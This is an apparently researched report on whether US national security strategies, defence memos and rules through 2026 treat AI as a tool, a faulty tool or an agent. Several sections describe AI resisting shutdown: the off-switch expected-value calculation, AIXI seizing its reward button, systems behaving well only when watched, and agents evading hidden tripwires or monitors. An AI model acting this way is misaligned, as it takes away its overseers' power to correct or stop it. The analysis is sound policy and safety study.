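# How national security strategy documents model AI as a tool or an agent

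## What it means to treat AI as a tool or as an agent

In a national security strategy, a government names the dangers it sees and explains how it plans to meet them. The United States released the first public one in 1987, according to Neal (2024), whose team at the University of Edinburgh has collected 575 security and defence documents from 113 countries. Think tanks also write strategies, and officials and researchers test such plans in wargames, where people play governments in an invented crisis. Artificial intelligence (AI) now appears in all of these. The writers often don't say what kind of thing they think an advanced AI system is, though their advice depends on it. A government that expects its systems to obey has good reason to build them before its rivals do, but if the systems might not obey, that government could also be the first to lose control of one.

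### Three models

Under the *tool model*, an AI system does what its operator wants, so the danger depends on who holds it. Like a fighter aircraft, a good system is an asset in friendly hands and a threat in a rival's. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) predict that AI will separate stronger states from weaker ones according to how fully they use it. A reader can accept that prediction without asking whether the systems obey their operators. Apart from a rival's strength, the typical danger in this model is *misuse*, which is harm that people deliberately do with an AI system that obeys them.

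In the *faulty-tool model*, AI can malfunction and people can misuse it by mistake, but it has no aims of its own, so testing before use and human supervision during use should be enough. The *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2024), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), fit this model almost completely. Their headings cover opaque systems, accuracy rates, unsuitable training data, safe testing, user training and emergency plans. None covers a system that works against the people supervising it.

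In the *agent model*, an AI system may pursue goals its operators did not choose, and may resist correction. The central worry is *alignment*, the degree to which a system's goals match those its developers or users intend (some official texts use the word more loosely). Poor alignment matters more as systems grow more capable, so writers who hold this model tend to write about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) or *superintelligence*. AGI is AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual task.

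However, a document's vocabulary does not reliably show whether it treats AI as a tool or as an agent. US officials have begun to say "superintelligence" when they mean AI in general. In the software industry, an "AI agent" is a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, and a defence ministry can order thousands of them while still treating AI as a tool.

*Loss of control* is even harder to define. Here it means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared published definitions and found disagreement about how capable a system must be and whether people could regain control. They propose three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but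 possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction.

Loss of control can have different causes. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", which they expect to happen occasionally even if researchers solve alignment. A text about loss of control may therefore rest on the faulty-tool model. It may even rest on the tool model, because defence writers used the phrase long before the current debate. Stix and colleagues found it applied to an enemy seizing an autonomous or nuclear weapon, stolen information, mishaps in air combat and interference with command and control.

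*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes another way to lose control of AI, in which the system is neither faulty nor hostile and people give control away. In its account, leaders invite AI into decisions about war because they fear what rivals are doing, and the sellers of such systems may have exaggerated the threats behind that fear.

### The "tool AI" debate

The contrast between tools and agents owes much to *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. He objected that the institute's staff simply assumed such a machine would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores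 the options and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to follow it.

Karnofsky described the difference using two short programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then reports A to the user, with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries A out. *Tools versus agents*, one of the responses to Karnofsky, shows why the last step matters with the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, to cure all diseases or to kill everyone. If the AI only reports these plans, a person can reject the second.

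Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the two steps in practically all modern software, and probably in AGI too. A system in tool mode might misread a question and rank the wrong answer first, but it would have no reason to deceive anyone because it would have no overarching want. This is the faulty-tool model described above, in which a system can make errors but has no motives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the institute, replied the same year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He argued that showing people a plan sounds harmless in English, but a programmer has to turn that instruction into something a machine can optimise, and choosing what to tell the user then becomes an action with consequences. In an example he took from a commenter, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine reports that death is certain, the patient commits suicide, and by the machine's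 measure the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the machine's advice, since even a chess computer's full explanation of a move is a search tree of billions of move sequences.

His most practical objection was about speed and cost. Cars adjust their own stability control, factory robots move without human approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, because waiting for a person would be too slow or too expensive, or would add too little. A military that expects to fight at that pace has the same reason to leave the person out.

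Karnofsky anticipated a version of this, which he called the "race for power": people might deliberately build agents to outrun other teams. He argued that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That remedy works less well in a race between states, where the people who would enforce the measures are also racing. Events have supported Yudkowsky's prediction about what would be built, since developers now compete to make systems that plan and act for long periods without a person. The 2012 exchange could not settle the separate question of whether such systems have goals of their own.

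### Why a goal-directed system might resist correction

Under the agent model, an AI system can have an incentive to resist shutdown even without a survival instinct or hostility toward its operators. Suppose a system always chooses the action with the highest expected score. It expects to score V if it keeps running and zero if its operators switch it off, which it estimates they will do with probability p. Its expected score is (1 − p)V if it leaves the switch alone and V − c if it disables the switch, where c is the score it loses by doing so. Disabling the switch is the better choice whenever pV exceeds c. The incentive to interfere therefore grows with both the estimated probability of shutdown and the score the system expects from running.

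Yudkowsky's more formal example is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent that acts to maximise a reward signal. People control the signal, so an agent that followed the equations would tend to take control of it from them. Yudkowsky reports that Hutter agreed, after some discussion, that AIXI would kill its users and seize the button that controls its reward.

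The calculation above assumes a system that maximises a score over the future, understands that its operators may interfere, and has some means of stopping them. Karnofsky complained that the institute also took the score-maximising machine as given. The calculation shows what would follow if people built such a system, but only experiments can show how closely real systems resemble it.

Modelling AI as an agent leads to different engineering than modelling it as a tool. In a conversation with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, suggested "tripwires", automatic mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it strayed from expected behaviour and that would be hidden from it. Hiding them assumes that the AGI might try to get around them, as an agent could but a tool would not.

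### Four questions to put to a document

Drafters rarely state a theory of machine motivation, but they do write about threats, safeguards and next steps. Four questions about those passages show how the drafters model AI.

| Question | Tool model | Faulty-tool model | Agent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the harm start? | With a rival or criminal who holds the system | With a defect or a user's mistake | With the system's pursuit of an end nobody chose |
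| What is supposed to keep control? | Ownership: secrecy, export controls, a lead over rivals | Testing, trained users, human supervision | Alignment, containment, a shutdown that works against resistance |
| What would count as failure? | A rival has the better system | An accident, such as a strike on the wrong target | People cannot stop or correct the system |
| What does the document recommend if control is uncertain? | The question hardly arises; build faster | Test more, keep a person in charge, then deploy | Limit, delay or do not build |

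A strategy that offers human supervision as its only safeguard treats AI as a faulty tool, even if it also discusses existential danger. Supervision suits a machine that fails in the same way whether or not anyone is watching, because the supervisor can see the failures and correct them. A system with its own aims might behave well while it is watched, so a clean record under supervision is weak evidence of how it behaves unsupervised.

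The last question is the most telling because many texts mention that AI could escape control, but far fewer adjust their timetable to account for it. If the risk changes none of a text's recommendations, it is not part of the model of AI that the text relies on.

A 2026 report on highly autonomous AI agents for cyber operations models AI as both a tool and an agent. It describes such agents as new tools for the states and criminals that run them, and as new threat actors if their operators lose control. The harm starts with a hostile operator in the first case and with the system in the second. The report lists misalignment, sabotage and cascading failures among several agents as ways to lose control, but only misalignment belongs to the agent model. RAND's 2025 list of five AGI problems also uses both models, since it includes new weapons and machines with agency.

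Their other answers also depend on whether AI is treated as a tool or an agent. They would restrict access and harden targets against hostile operators, while for a government's own agents they want built-in safeguards and senior approval of the riskiest operations. Failure in the first case means that defenders cannot keep up, and in the second that rogue agents sustain themselves and resist shutdown. Where control is uncertain, they recommend research into safeguards and agreed limits on use, which assumes that states will build the agents anyway. They expect hostile operators to use AI as a tool, but treat loss of control over agents as a surprise that is unlikely with early systems and possibly more serious. A minister with one budget could reasonably read that as a reason to fund defences against hostile operators.

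### What content analyses have counted

Researchers have coded and counted the words of security strategies for some years, but none of the studies described here sorts texts by the three models. CNTR Monitor's *A Global Perspective on New Military Technologies in National Security Strategies* (2024) covers 19 strategies that 12 countries published between 2016 and 2023. It leaves out China because the team needed texts in English or another language it could code. The coders used 18 categories of technology with 159 subcategories. All 12 countries mentioned computing, and AI made up 17.61 per cent of the codes in that category, behind cyber security and defence at 20.75 per cent. The researchers found the references to AI vague about actual uses. The coding scheme is itself biased, because it lists AI beside data science and high-performance computing, as something a state owns or faces.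 A passage about a system acting for itself would have no obvious place under that heading.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to the question. They applied 30 codes to 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press. They distinguished threat language, which names an adversary, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures, from risk language, which describes diffuse future harm and leads to ordinary regulation. They counted 696 references to China in the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. Militarisation accounted for 10.67 per cent of the codings in that report and regulation for 3.34 per cent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarisation accounted for 1.60 per cent and regulation for 20.32 per cent.

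In these two government texts, threat language roughly matches the tool model and risk language the faulty-tool model. This doesn't hold for every text. The paper also classes the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI as threat language, though the threat there is the technology itself and no rival appears. Counting uses of "threat" therefore can't show where the harm starts. The paper's 659 codings of "control" can't show this either, because the published totals don't separate control over machines from control over exports.

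Another reason for caution is that defence bodies tended to write in terms of threats and civilian departments in terms of risks, so what looks like a belief about AI may partly be an office's habit of wording. Strategy documents also have conventions as a genre. *Understanding National Security Strategies Through Time* (Chin, Skinner and Yoo, 2023) used quantitative text analysis on American strategies and found long-term continuities across Democratic and Republican administrations, with managing great-power competition a constant theme of the recent documents. Drafters who inherit that form have an established way to describe rival states as actors, but no established way to describe AI as one.

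### What public texts can hide

Some of the evidence is classified. UNIDIR advises governments to consider publishing a version of their defence AI strategy alongside a fuller classified one, and a government's real views on losing control of AI could appear only in the classified version.

*Fighting Words* (Gannon, 2025) treats published strategies as performances for voters, allies and adversaries at once. A government that doubts its own AI systems has obvious reasons not to say so where rivals can read it. Still, across more than 400 documents from 92 countries, how prominently and warmly one state wrote about another helped predict crises and diplomatic visits the following year. But this result concerns what governments write about each other, and their statements about a technology may bind them less.

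A strategy also does not always have a single author. Defense One's *Men lie, strategies lie—numbers don't* (2026) found two voices in the 2026 US National Defense Strategy, one political and one professional, with the political voice dominant in the introduction and conclusion. A preface may therefore treat AI as a tool even though other people wrote the body with AI's faults in mind.

Omissions are the hardest part of these documents to interpret. By the same count, the 2026 strategy mentions AI once, compared with four times in 2022 and twice in the shorter 2018 summary. The Pentagon had issued a separate memo on AI in January 2026, so the drop is not good evidence that it was losing interest. Mentions of Taiwan fell from four to none, and few readers would infer that American planners had stopped thinking about the island. A risk's absence is better evidence when the previous edition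 included it, because that suggests somebody decided to take it out.

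## US defence and national security strategies

Between 2018 and 2026, American officials changed their views on how fast to adopt AI, how far to trust the companies that build it, and what to call it, but they mostly continued to describe it as a tool, sometimes one with faults. A 2024 memorandum, since rescinded by President Trump, comes nearest to the agent model. The most revealing text is a Pentagon memo from January 2026, which raises the possibility of "imperfect alignment" and then tells the department to go ahead anyway.

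### The 2018 strategy and the 2021 commission

The Pentagon published a summary of its 2018 AI strategy in February 2019 and kept the strategy itself classified. The summary calls for "information, tools, and systems to empower, not replace, those who serve" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2019). It also gives priority to systems that would take over "tedious cognitive or physical tasks" from people, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence.

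In a passage that appears in Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019), the US Department of Defense warned that going without AI would lead to "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people", weaker alliances and declining prosperity. It also called China's military AI destabilising. The department modelled AI as a tool that does the tedious parts of a job, which raises little concern about control. However, it made its new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center responsible for ethics and safety as well as adoption, so it expected some ordinary faults.

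Two years later the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) put rivalry with China first. Congress had created the commission in 2018, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. The Washington Times (2021) quotes the commissioners on China: "[W]e must win the AI competition". Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report* reports that they wanted the government to "act now to field AI systems".

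NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* opens with an unusually frank admission that AI is hard to describe. The commissioners rejected comparisons with a stealth bomber, the race to the moon and even electricity, but they settled on Thomas Edison's description of electricity as "a field of fields". The phrase conveys how widely AI will spread, but it still treats AI as something people apply, and the commissioners' remedies follow from that view. In NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), one chapter deals with autonomous weapons and the risks of AI-enabled warfare, and another is titled "Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems".

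Justified confidence is an engineering idea, in which people test a machine and watch it at work until they have enough evidence to rely on it. It suits a machine with faults better than a system that might behave differently when tested. The commission therefore treated AI as a tool in the contest with China, and as a faulty tool when it considered the equipment itself. It also thought that speed and testing supported each other, since commanders would not use systems they could not trust. The Pentagon's leaders took a different view in 2026.

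### From the 2024 memorandum to the 2026 defence strategy

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. He wanted agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly, but he also asked the government's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two such models before their release. Testers would check whether people could misuse a model to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether the model could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously or automate the development of other models that could.

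Those last two checks bring the memorandum closer to the agent model than any other text discussed here. They are still compatible with the tool model, since a person could start a malicious program and then leave it running. The memorandum also did not require anyone to delay a release after a bad result. Its response to uncertain control was therefore more testing, which is how one would treat a faulty tool.

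The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the Trump administration dropped NSM-25 because it objected to "ideological mandates" that burdened adoption and to dependence on single vendors. Neither objection concerns the tests for autonomous behaviour, which were dropped with the rest of the memorandum.

By then the administration had published its own approach in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, quotes its central claim that the country is in "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan was to innovate faster than competitors and remove regulatory barriers. In that framing, harm comes from a rival winning the race, and staying ahead keeps Americans safe.

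The plan departs from this frame when it acknowledges that researchers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output, which makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It proposes a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. This passage seriously addresses AI as a faulty tool, and the research would be just as useful to someone who models AI as an agent. However, the plan treats unpredictability as an obstacle to using AI in defence, not as a reason to slow the race.

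The National Security Strategy of late 2025 names AI, biotechnology and quantum computing as fields in which American technology and standards should lead the world. This goal concerns market share and influence, and the strategy doesn't discuss whether AI systems obey their operators.

The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 mentions AI only once, as one of the new technologies that arms production should adopt. This is too little to classify the strategy as treating AI as a tool or an agent.

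The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, most recently published in 2026, is also a poor test, because its analysts report on dangers from foreign states and groups and don't recommend policy. An American military system that stopped obeying its operators would be a domestic failure, so the omission of that risk from the assessment would show little about what the analysts believe.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy memo of January 2026

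On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. It was one of three coordinated memos that day, as Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains. Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and called the change a race.

The plan centres on seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader. Three concern fighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to discover new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Ender's Foundry improves simulations. Two projects concern intelligence. Open Arsenal is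 supposed to turn intelligence into weapons within hours, and Project Grant is meant to make deterrence less static through "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". GenAI.mil gives the department's three million personnel access to commercial models at every classification level, and Enterprise Agents develops AI agents for office work.

In these names, "agent" means what it does in the software industry. Hegseth treats agents as tools that the department develops and deploys, and the only adversaries in the memo are foreign armed forces.

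Project leaders had six months from the signing to give a first demonstration with the system's intended users, and they report progress every month. Every military department and combatant command had 30 days to name at least three more projects on the same pattern. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the effort, ranks this larger set "by speed and impact".

Hegseth also told the office to create measures of deployment speed and of "operational cycle-time", meaning how quickly a unit can finish a round of work and begin the next. Other measures cover how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. Hegseth wants these measures to be the main basis for deciding which AI work the department funds and which it drops. He asks for no comparable measure of errors, accidents or near misses, so a project leader who delays to investigate odd behaviour scores worse on the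 measures used to decide funding, with no other measure in the memo to offset the loss.

New models are to reach users within 30 days of public release, and Hegseth made the ability to do this a primary criterion for buying models. This leaves the department little time for its own tests, so it would have to rely heavily on whatever tests the developer had run. Because a very large number of people may receive the same model at once, an undetected fault could appear across the force in the same month.

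He calls the things that slow this down "blockers". He lists data sharing, hiring and contracting rules, but also "test and evaluation and certification", which in the faulty-tool model are the main protection against accidents. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in statute, including those testing rules that the Pentagon wrote itself. Officials are to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

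The memo gives plain answers to most of the four questions from the previous section. It identifies a faster enemy and the department's own bureaucracy as the sources of harm. It defines failure as American troops using an old AI model, and bases control on ownership and contracts. It does not mention human supervision of the use of force, which a separate directive on autonomous weapons covers. Documents that model AI as a tool usually omit the fourth question, about uncertain control, but Hegseth answered it.

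### What "imperfect alignment" can mean

In a single sentence under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth says he wants the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He doesn't define alignment, which could mean at least four things.

On the most mundane reading, Hegseth's sentence about alignment could mean that offices should start before every plan and rulebook agrees. His two other uses of the word both concern policy. He describes his order as "aligned with America's AI Action Plan", and he wants older guidance to align with the memo. This reading also fits the rest of the paragraph fairly well, which is about cycle times and adoption rates. The risk would then be duplication and confusion, which few people would object to accepting.

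"Alignment" could also loosely mean reliability. An imperfectly aligned system would then misread an instruction or label a truck as a missile launcher. This reading fits the complaint about testing and Hegseth's hope that "failure accelerates learning and improvement". The department would be accepting more accidents for faster progress. Some of those accidents could kill people, but investigators could find the cause and engineers could correct it.

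A third possibility is that Hegseth had the vendors in mind. AI companies use "alignment" for training that makes a model follow their values and refuse certain requests. Later in the memo he objects to models with ideological "tuning" and to usage policies that limit lawful military applications. He ordered contract language allowing "any lawful use", a demand that soon led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The sentence about imperfect alignment makes more sense if it means doing without some of the vendor's safety training than if it means accepting models with the vendor's values built in, because a page later he tells the department to stop buying such models. The accepted risk would then be misuse, because a model with less safety training would refuse fewer harmful requests from its own users.

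Researchers use the last meaning, which concerns the system's own aims. If Hegseth meant this, he knowingly accepted some chance of fielding systems that pursue goals nobody chose, including systems that help run a kill chain. That would be the most direct acceptance of this danger in any text in this section. But nothing else in the memo suggests that he had this meaning in mind. The memo doesn't mention containment, deception or resistance to shutdown.

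The drafters probably used a fashionable word loosely, to describe any system that doesn't quite do what its users want, whatever the cause. That is less alarming than a deliberate gamble, but it means the word covers severe cases as well as mild ones. An officer who discovered an agent hiding its actions from its operators could find the same advice in this sentence as one dealing with a clumsy user interface.

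A little arithmetic shows why the meaning matters. Suppose the department can field a system today or first spend t months looking for alignment problems. Each month of waiting costs L in lost advantage. The search lowers the chance of a serious failure from p to q, and the failure would cost H. Fielding today is the better choice if

L × t > (p − q) × H

If the search cut the chance of failure from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, waiting would be worthwhile whenever a failure would do more than 25 times as much harm as the delay. Many accidents would do less harm than that, at least for a country that expected a war soon. For a permanent loss of control, the harm, H, is so large that even a tiny reduction in its probability could justify months of work. Hegseth's sentence treats the harm from delay as greater than the expected harm it would prevent for every system and every kind of failure, though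 his seven projects range from office software to battle management.

The same inequality can also be used to argue in his favour, because whether a delay makes things safer depends on how people use the time. If the search finds nothing, because tests for misalignment are poor or because people spend the months on paperwork, then p equals q and waiting gains nothing.

### The case for speed and its critics

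Hegseth's supporters argue from the need to move faster than a rival. "Speed wins; speed dominates", Hegseth said in remarks quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, has argued that the department used too little AI in the past, according to Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. If that is right, a cautious official who delays a useful system also puts soldiers at risk, though this harm is easy to overlook because it won't appear in any accident report. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reports that this thinking has led the Pentagon to treat delay itself as a strategic risk.

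Safety is also an argument for speed. The memo describes models as "becoming smarter and more robust every day". If newer models really are more robust, a unit that waits a year for approval spends that year using a less robust one. Frequent small releases can also expose faults while the stakes are low. Commercial software companies work this way, and Hegseth wants the department to copy them.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the plan measures success by how fast the department adopts new technology and ignores reliability and performance. This is slightly overstated, because Hegseth also asks for measures of mission impact, which is a kind of performance. The criticism about reliability is still valid, because a system can have a large effect on a mission and still fail in ways that none of the memo's measures would record.

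The comparison with commercial software is the weakest part of the case for speed. A company that ships a faulty update sees complaints within hours and can withdraw it. A military may first use a system heavily in a war, when withdrawing it carries serious risks and the enemy is trying to make it fail. Learning from failure also requires somebody to notice it. If a system gives plausible but wrong advice, or behaves well only when observed, fast cycles will mostly lead to more use of the system and a record that looks reassuring.

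Neither side disputes the memo's premise that the contest is a race and a rival's progress is the main danger, though that premise depends on modelling AI as a tool.

### The June 2026 memorandum

Five months after Hegseth's memo, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced NSM-25. Analysts have read it in opposite ways. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, describes it as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. Klare thinks the administration has become more cautious, partly because of "rogue behavior by advanced AI models", by which he means cases where models got around programmers' restrictions.

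These accounts compare NSPM-11 with different documents. It puts more emphasis on speed than Biden's memorandum, requiring agencies to give staff the most advanced models "without delay" and remove unnecessary barriers. But it is more cautious than Hegseth's memo, because it requires the rigorous testing and evaluation that he had listed among the blockers. It also gives officials 120 days to write standard methods for that testing and calls for a roadmap that includes an AI test range. Klare's explanation of the motive is harder to confirm, because the memorandum never mentions models that evade restrictions and gives protecting American forces as the reason for its assurance measures.

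The document defines "steerability" as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives. This is close to what researchers mean by alignment, and Trump told agencies to prioritize research on it. Someone who thought of AI purely as equipment would have little reason to write about its internal behaviour. The document defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", but doesn't address a system that works against the correction.

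Their definition of AI incident response has the same gap. It covers lost data and degraded performance, "including technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks", so an incident comes from either a defect or an enemy. An AI system that worked well but towards the wrong goal would not fit easily into either category.

The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The concern is that somebody else might switch a system off, rather than that the system might prove impossible to switch off. Under the tool model this is sensible, since no army wants its equipment to stop working when a supplier objects to a war. Under the agent model it has a drawback, because the developer may be the first to notice that a model is misbehaving and the best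 able to intervene. The government would have to keep that ability itself, and the memorandum provides for it only in general terms, though a classified annex may go further.

### "Super Intelligence" as an official term

In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" made AI sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super" received 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. On 29 September he signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence", or "SI", in correspondence, reports and policy documents.

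The Navy was among the first services to comply, in October (Simkins, 2026, *A 'super' rebrand*). In November the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs Hegseth's projects, became the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, spoke in a statement of using "sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*). Programmes and contracts continued as before.

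AI researchers usually associate the word "superintelligence" with concerns about control. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. Stanley, by contrast, used the word for something the United States owns and uses to win.

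The order's legal definition shows how little had changed, because it gives super intelligence the same meaning that federal law already gives artificial intelligence. That law describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". NSPM-11 relies on the same definition. The definition assumes that a system pursues the objectives people give it, so it does not cover systems that pursue other objectives, which are the concern of the agent model. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, which could in principle change this.

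*Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) confirms that the order changed no existing regulation and marked no technical advance. The president came closest to a new assumption in December, when he said, "Sometimes it might be too super", and added that the country had to be a little careful (quoted in Giella). He attached no policy to the remark.

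The relabelling will make future strategies harder to interpret. Until September 2026, an official who wrote "superintelligence" probably meant machines more capable than people, but the word may now refer to a chatbot that drafts memos. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, expects Congress to keep "artificial intelligence" and reserve "superintelligence" for models near or past the threshold researchers have in mind, so Congress and the executive branch may soon use the new term differently.

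### How the texts compare

| Document | Date | Model of AI | Stated source of danger | Advice on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI strategy (public summary) | 2018, released February 2019 | Tool, with some allowance for faults | China, and failure to adopt AI | Adopt, starting with tedious tasks |
| National Security Commission on AI, final report | March 2021 | Tool in the contest with China, faulty tool in the field | China's progress; unreliable systems | Field systems now and build justified confidence in them |
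| National Security Memorandum 25 | October 2024, rescinded June 2026 | Faulty tool, with elements of the agent model | Rivals, misuse, and models capable of autonomous harm | Adopt quickly, with voluntary testing before release |
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Tool, with one faulty-tool passage | A rival that wins the race; unpredictable models | Innovate faster and remove regulation |
| National Security Strategy | Late 2025 | Tool | Loss of technological leadership | Stay ahead |
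| Department of War AI strategy memo | 9 January 2026 | Tool | Faster adversaries and internal "blockers" | Speed outweighs "imperfect alignment" |
| National Defense Strategy | January 2026 | Too little text to classify | None specific to AI | Adopt AI in arms production |
| Intelligence threat assessment | 2026 | Weak test, because it covers threats from abroad | Foreign states and groups | None; analysts do not recommend policy |
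| NSPM-11 | June 2026 | Faulty tool, with an interest in "internal behavior" | Adversaries, vendors, malfunctions | Accelerate, with rigorous testing |
| "Super Intelligence" order | 29 September 2026 | Unchanged: systems with "human-defined objectives" | None | None; it changes the name |

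## US rules, contracts and laws on keeping control of AI

Officials have to specify the failure a rule is meant to prevent, so rules are clearer evidence than strategies of what they expect to go wrong with AI. US rules mostly address weapons hitting the wrong target, operators misunderstanding their equipment, enemies interfering with it and suppliers restricting its use. They require that people be able to switch a system off, but they don't require the off switch to work if the system resists.

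### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the Pentagon's main rule on weapons that choose their own targets. It replaced a 2012 version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected.

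The armed forces must design both kinds of weapon so that people can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who interprets the standard as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. An officer could assess an area, activate the weapon and let it attack without approving every shot. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for reusing the 2012 wording without making it clearer. Some flexibility is reasonable, since there is less time for judgment when a ship's gun faces a salvo of missiles than when a drone searches a town. But the wording also lets an official defend almost any level of judgment as appropriate.

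Senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, check the weapon's design and test plans and must approve it. Before the armed forces field the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering in a second review. The reviewers look for evidence that the weapon performs under realistic conditions and that trained operators understand its controls. They also check that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

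A large enough change to the algorithms, mission or targets requires a new review at both stages. That requirement is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's January 2026 demand for new AI models within 30 days of their release, at least if such a model is built into a weapon.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are certain human-supervised defensive systems that fire at objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

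The directive is mainly meant to prevent an "unintended engagement", which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The glossary lists causes of failure such as human error, coding errors, lost communications, jamming, decoys, enemy hacking and unexpected situations on the battlefield. These are defects, mistakes and hostile acts by people, as expected under the faulty-tool model.

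But the list is open-ended, and an unintended engagement is defined by its result, so a weapon that attacked the wrong people in pursuit of its own goal would still count as one. A system that hid its activity or copied itself to another computer would not count, because it would have used no force.

The department also openly accepts some risk. It says minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking. This is a normal way to think about weapons, all of which sometimes miss. It works because the harm from one failure is limited and testers can estimate how often failures happen, but neither is true of a permanent loss of control.

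The directive's biggest gap is its scope, which excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon. An AI agent that wrote battle plans could therefore fall outside it. So could an agent that broke into enemy networks, even though it would have better opportunities than a missile to escape its operators' control. Software that finds and ranks targets for a person to choose from may count as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which needs no senior review, even if the person nearly always accepts the top-ranked target.

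### The "governable" principle

In February 2020, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles that require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the last principle, the department designs its AI with the ability to avoid unintended consequences and "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate ...". The 2023 directive applies all five principles to weapons.

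Like the directive, this principle fits the faulty-tool model, because it relies on somebody noticing the behaviour and stopping the system. A broken machine may prevent one of these steps by accident, but it has no tendency to prevent the one people are relying on.

The difference affects how much protection engineers get from having several safeguards. Suppose a monitor misses dangerous behaviour one time in 100, and an off switch fails one time in 100. The chance that both fail is

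P(monitor fails) × P(switch fails, given that the monitor has failed)

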